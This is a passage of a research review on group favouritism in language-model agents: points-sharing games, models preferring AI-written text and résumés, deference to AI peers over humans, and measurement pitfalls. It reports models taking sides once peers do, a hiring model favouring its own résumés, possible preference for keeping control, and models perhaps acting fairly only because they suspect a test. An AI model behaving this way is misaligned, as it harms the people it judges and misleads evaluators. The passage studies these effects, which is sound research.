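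Chen tested whether favouritism changes when an agent can keep points for itself. Eight agents in two groups, with names such as Blue and Gold, shared out points for ten rounds. Each agent then made several separate decisions, each involving one in-group member and one out-group member. In one task, the agent divided ten points between them and kept none. In the other, it could also keep points for itself. Chen measured favouritism as the in-group member's points minus the out-group member's. To measure the effect of the group labels, Chen hid the earlier rounds and compared decisions made with and without visible labels. The study used 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models in about 4,400 sets of eight agents.

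Twelve of the OpenAI models showed a large label effect in the costless task, with a median of about 6 points. The median fell to about 2 points in the costly task.

The wording of the task in which agents had nothing at stake seems to encourage extreme choices. Its prompt included the sentence "you receive nothing either way", and when Chen deleted only that sentence, the share of decisions that gave one side all ten points fell from more than half to a quarter. When agents could keep points, no decision did this. Chen suggests that having nothing at stake encourages a model to act out its group membership.

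Part of the fall, however, occurs because agents that keep points have fewer to give away. An agent that keeps four points has only six to give, so it can't favour anyone by more than six. In the wording tests, agents kept about four points and the label effect was about 2.6. If they treated the two recipients alike when they saw no labels, they gave about 4.3 points to the in-group member and 1.7 to the other, so the in-group member got 72 per cent of what they gave away. In the costless task, GPT-4.1 mini had a label effect of 6.2 points, which works out at 81 per cent. The label effect may therefore have shrunk much less as a share of what agents give than it did in points.

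As with people, the label mattered less when agents knew something else about the recipients. In a version with rich and poor groups, GPT-4.1 mini favoured its own group by 6.7 points when the prompt left out everyone's wealth and by 4.0 points when the prompt included it. Among agents that hadn't seen any earlier rounds, those running on 11 of the 15 OpenAI models also gave more to the poorer of two strangers.

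### Following the group's example

In the task where agents could keep points for themselves, seeing the earlier rounds increased favouritism much more than the label alone did. It added about 3.5 to 8 points of favouritism in 11 of the 15 OpenAI models. The effect grew with the number of rounds until it levelled off, and it extended to newcomers who had a group's label but had never played. Part of the increase arose simply because most agents kept fewer points after seeing the earlier rounds and so had more to divide.

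To find out what agents were learning from these rounds, Chen replaced the real record with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone divided the points evenly. In a third, the agent's own group favoured the other group. In a fourth, groups favoured themselves, but the in-group member who could now receive points had been stingy to the agent and the out-group member had been generous. The table shows favouritism in points for six of the models.

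| Model | Groups favoured themselves | Everyone divided evenly | Own group favoured the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.2 | 0.9 | −5.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

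Favouritism nearly disappeared when agents had seen everyone divide evenly, and all 18 models favoured the out-group after seeing their own group favour it. Most models also sided with a generous outsider over a stingy member of their own group, although GPT-4.1 mini and three other small OpenAI models still preferred the insider.

GPT-6 Astra, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 showed almost no label effect in the live games, where Astra divided the points evenly in 590 of its 592 replies. Every agent in those games had divided evenly from the start, so Astra never saw any agent favour a group. But after reading the invented record in which groups favoured themselves, Astra favoured its own group by 5.6 points. The figure was 5.0 when the record showed only other agents' choices and 0.2 when it showed only Astra's own past choices.

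Opus 5.5 is an exception. It followed its group's example fairly strongly when the group was generous to outsiders, but hardly at all when the group favoured itself. So models don't always copy the favouritism they see, though nobody has shown what in Opus's training makes the difference.

Chen concludes that models favour their group because they conform to what they have seen it do. This also fits what happened after two members of an agent's own group had picked on it for five rounds. With GPT-5.6 Terra, favouritism towards the in-group was later 2.3 points if nobody intervened, 6.1 if the culprits apologised, 6.9 if they returned the points and 9.3 if the rest of the group publicly reprimanded them. Unlike an apology from the culprits, a reprimand from the rest of the group shows the agent what its group approves of.

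An even simpler explanation is that language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, and a long record of Blue agents giving to Blue agents is a very clear pattern. It may not matter much for predicting behaviour which explanation is right, because under either one, a model that seems fair when tested alone could start taking sides after it joins agents that already do. Labels would still matter, because some agents must favour their group before others can copy them.

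Chen's experiments included no human groups. If the results also apply to human groups, agents might copy what they mostly saw other AI systems do, whether that was putting one another first or putting people first.

### A taste for AI-written text

Laurito and colleagues (PNAS, 2025) had models choose between two descriptions of the same product, scientific paper or film, one written by a person and the other by a language model. Żatuchin (2026) re-analysed the results in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*. The five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77 and 95 per cent of the time, whereas human judges chose them 36 per cent of the time.

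Models may favour AI-written text because they recognise it as the work of their own kind, or because of its style. Żatuchin tested whether each model particularly favoured its own writing. With product descriptions, models chose their own text over a person's 79 per cent of the time and another model's text over a person's 78 per cent of the time. Across all three kinds of text, the extra preference for their own writing was about 2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −1 to 5).

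This makes it unlikely that self-recognition explains much of the result. Models could still be detecting AI writing in general, but a shared preference for a certain style explains the data just as well, because a model usually writes in the style it rates highly. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by showing models the same text with different authors' names on it, or by asking people to imitate a chatbot's style. The models tested were also fairly old, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and newer ones may have different preferences.

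Models' preference for AI-written text can harm people even if it is only a preference for style. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) reports that models screening job applicants preferred résumés they had written to equivalent ones by humans. The preference remained when the researchers controlled for quality, and it was stronger in larger models. An applicant who writes their own résumé could therefore lose a job to someone no better qualified who used the employer's screening model to write theirs.

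### Does it matter whether the other side is human?

A more direct test is to tell a model which participants are human. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had 64 agents in two groups share out points using tables like Tajfel's. The agents favoured their own group when both groups were AI agents, but not when the researchers described the other group as entirely human. In that case, they chose options near the middle of the table. The favouritism could persist, however, when agents were unsure whether the others were human.

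Agents that believed the other group was human therefore treated it better than an out-group of AI agents, the opposite of what we would expect if they were loyal to other AI systems. Wang and colleagues think that models have learned a norm of treating people fairly, which applies only when they believe they are dealing with a person. This could matter in practice, because an agent often can't tell whether a person sent the email it receives. However, the experiment could have missed a small bias, and its prompt cast the agents as school students, an odd role for an AI system facing a group of humans.

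Models may still be more easily swayed by other AI systems than by people. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, gave 12 openly available models questions with one correct answer, after showing them seven other participants who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted the wrong answer 17.4 per cent of the time when the participants were labelled as AI assistants, 11.8 per cent when they were labelled as human, and 13.3 per cent when they had no labels.

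The second figure isn't significantly different from the unlabelled one, so these models gave extra weight to AI systems but didn't clearly give less to people. Invented teams had a larger effect, with 16.4 per cent for the model's own team and 4.2 per cent for the other, Group Green. In this task, being in Group Green reduced an outsider's influence much more than being human did. Soffer and colleagues suggest that training models to defer to people may protect human opinions. They also note that models may have assumed the unlabelled participants were human, in which case the human label would have added no information.

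Most of these effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. The rate for unlabelled participants fell to 6.7 per cent, and only the invented teams still made a significant difference. The study didn't test the leading models, which now usually reason before they answer hard questions and so may be less affected.

Trust in someone's judgement is also different from concern for them. Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, asked models to rate how much they would trust a human expert and an algorithm with various tasks. In 2024, all eight models rated the human expert higher on average. But when the models saw ten predictions from each and had to bet $100 on either the human or the algorithm, they tended to choose the algorithm. When the task was predicting whether offenders would reoffend,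 for example, they chose the algorithm about 70 per cent of the time, although the human was the better predictor in half the trials.

Bo and colleagues repeated this in January 2026 with newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. These models mostly bet on whichever predictor had done better, and their remaining preference for the algorithm was no longer statistically significant (p = .06). Their average ratings for humans and algorithms were about equal, though they rated the algorithm higher on more of the tasks. The 2024 results were therefore a poor guide to models released about a year later.

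Capable models also seem to involve people when it is useful. In *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen 3.8 27B brought in a human in 82.5 per cent of their first decisions when the human had the shorter route to the goal. When the routes were equally long, they always acted themselves. This could reflect a slight preference for keeping control, or just the lack of any benefit in handing over the task.

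### Can a points game measure concern?

Points in these games are worth nothing to a model, so it can divide them evenly without caring about anyone. Even in Chen's costly task, the cost exists only in the prompt, whereas a person who gives up £1 to spare someone a shock really loses £1. Changing the total from 4 coins to 100 made little difference to GPT-4.1 mini.

A more realistic experiment would give an agent a job, such as dividing limited computing time between requests from a person and from another AI system. Researchers could keep the requests identical except for the apparent sender. They could also make the agent's own task harder to finish if it helped the person.

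Self-reports can mislead here too. In another of Chen's experiments, one group excluded, blamed and robbed another for five rounds. No agent running on GPT-4.1 or GPT-6 Astra said it would leave the mistreated group, yet all gave up three of their ten points to leave when they could.

The wording of a prompt can affect results as much as the factor being tested. When Chen rewrote the costly task in plain prose, the effect that seeing earlier rounds had on GPT-4.1 mini fell from 3.8 points to about zero. In the nine stronger models, the effect remained substantial under all four wordings Chen tried.

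Models have also been trained on descriptions of many of the experiments that researchers adapt for them. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) repeated Solomon Asch's conformity study, in which actors all give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B never followed the group when the prompt described an ordinary task, but followed it 83 per cent of the time when the prompt named the experiment. It sometimes stated the right answer before giving the wrong one. Two Llama models hardly ever conformed with either prompt.

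Bose told the model which experiment it was in, so the study doesn't show that models can recognise an experiment without being told. Some of Chen's results are also hard to explain as recitation. A model repeating the textbook account of minimal groups would favour its own group, but these models favoured the other group when members of their own group had favoured it. Still, a model might treat people fairly because it suspects its fairness is being tested, and most of these studies can't rule that out.

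Refusals can also make bias harder to measure. When Bose asked gpt-oss-120B to divide points between invented groups, it refused in 10 to 24 per cent of cases, depending on the version of the task. Giving it a personality, whether agreeable or disagreeable, cut this to less than 5 per cent. Bose's software at first counted the refusals as unreadable answers because it didn't recognise the curly apostrophes in them. If a model refuses more often in one condition than in another, the remaining answers are no longer comparable, and researchers can't tell from them whether they are overestimating or underestimating the bias.
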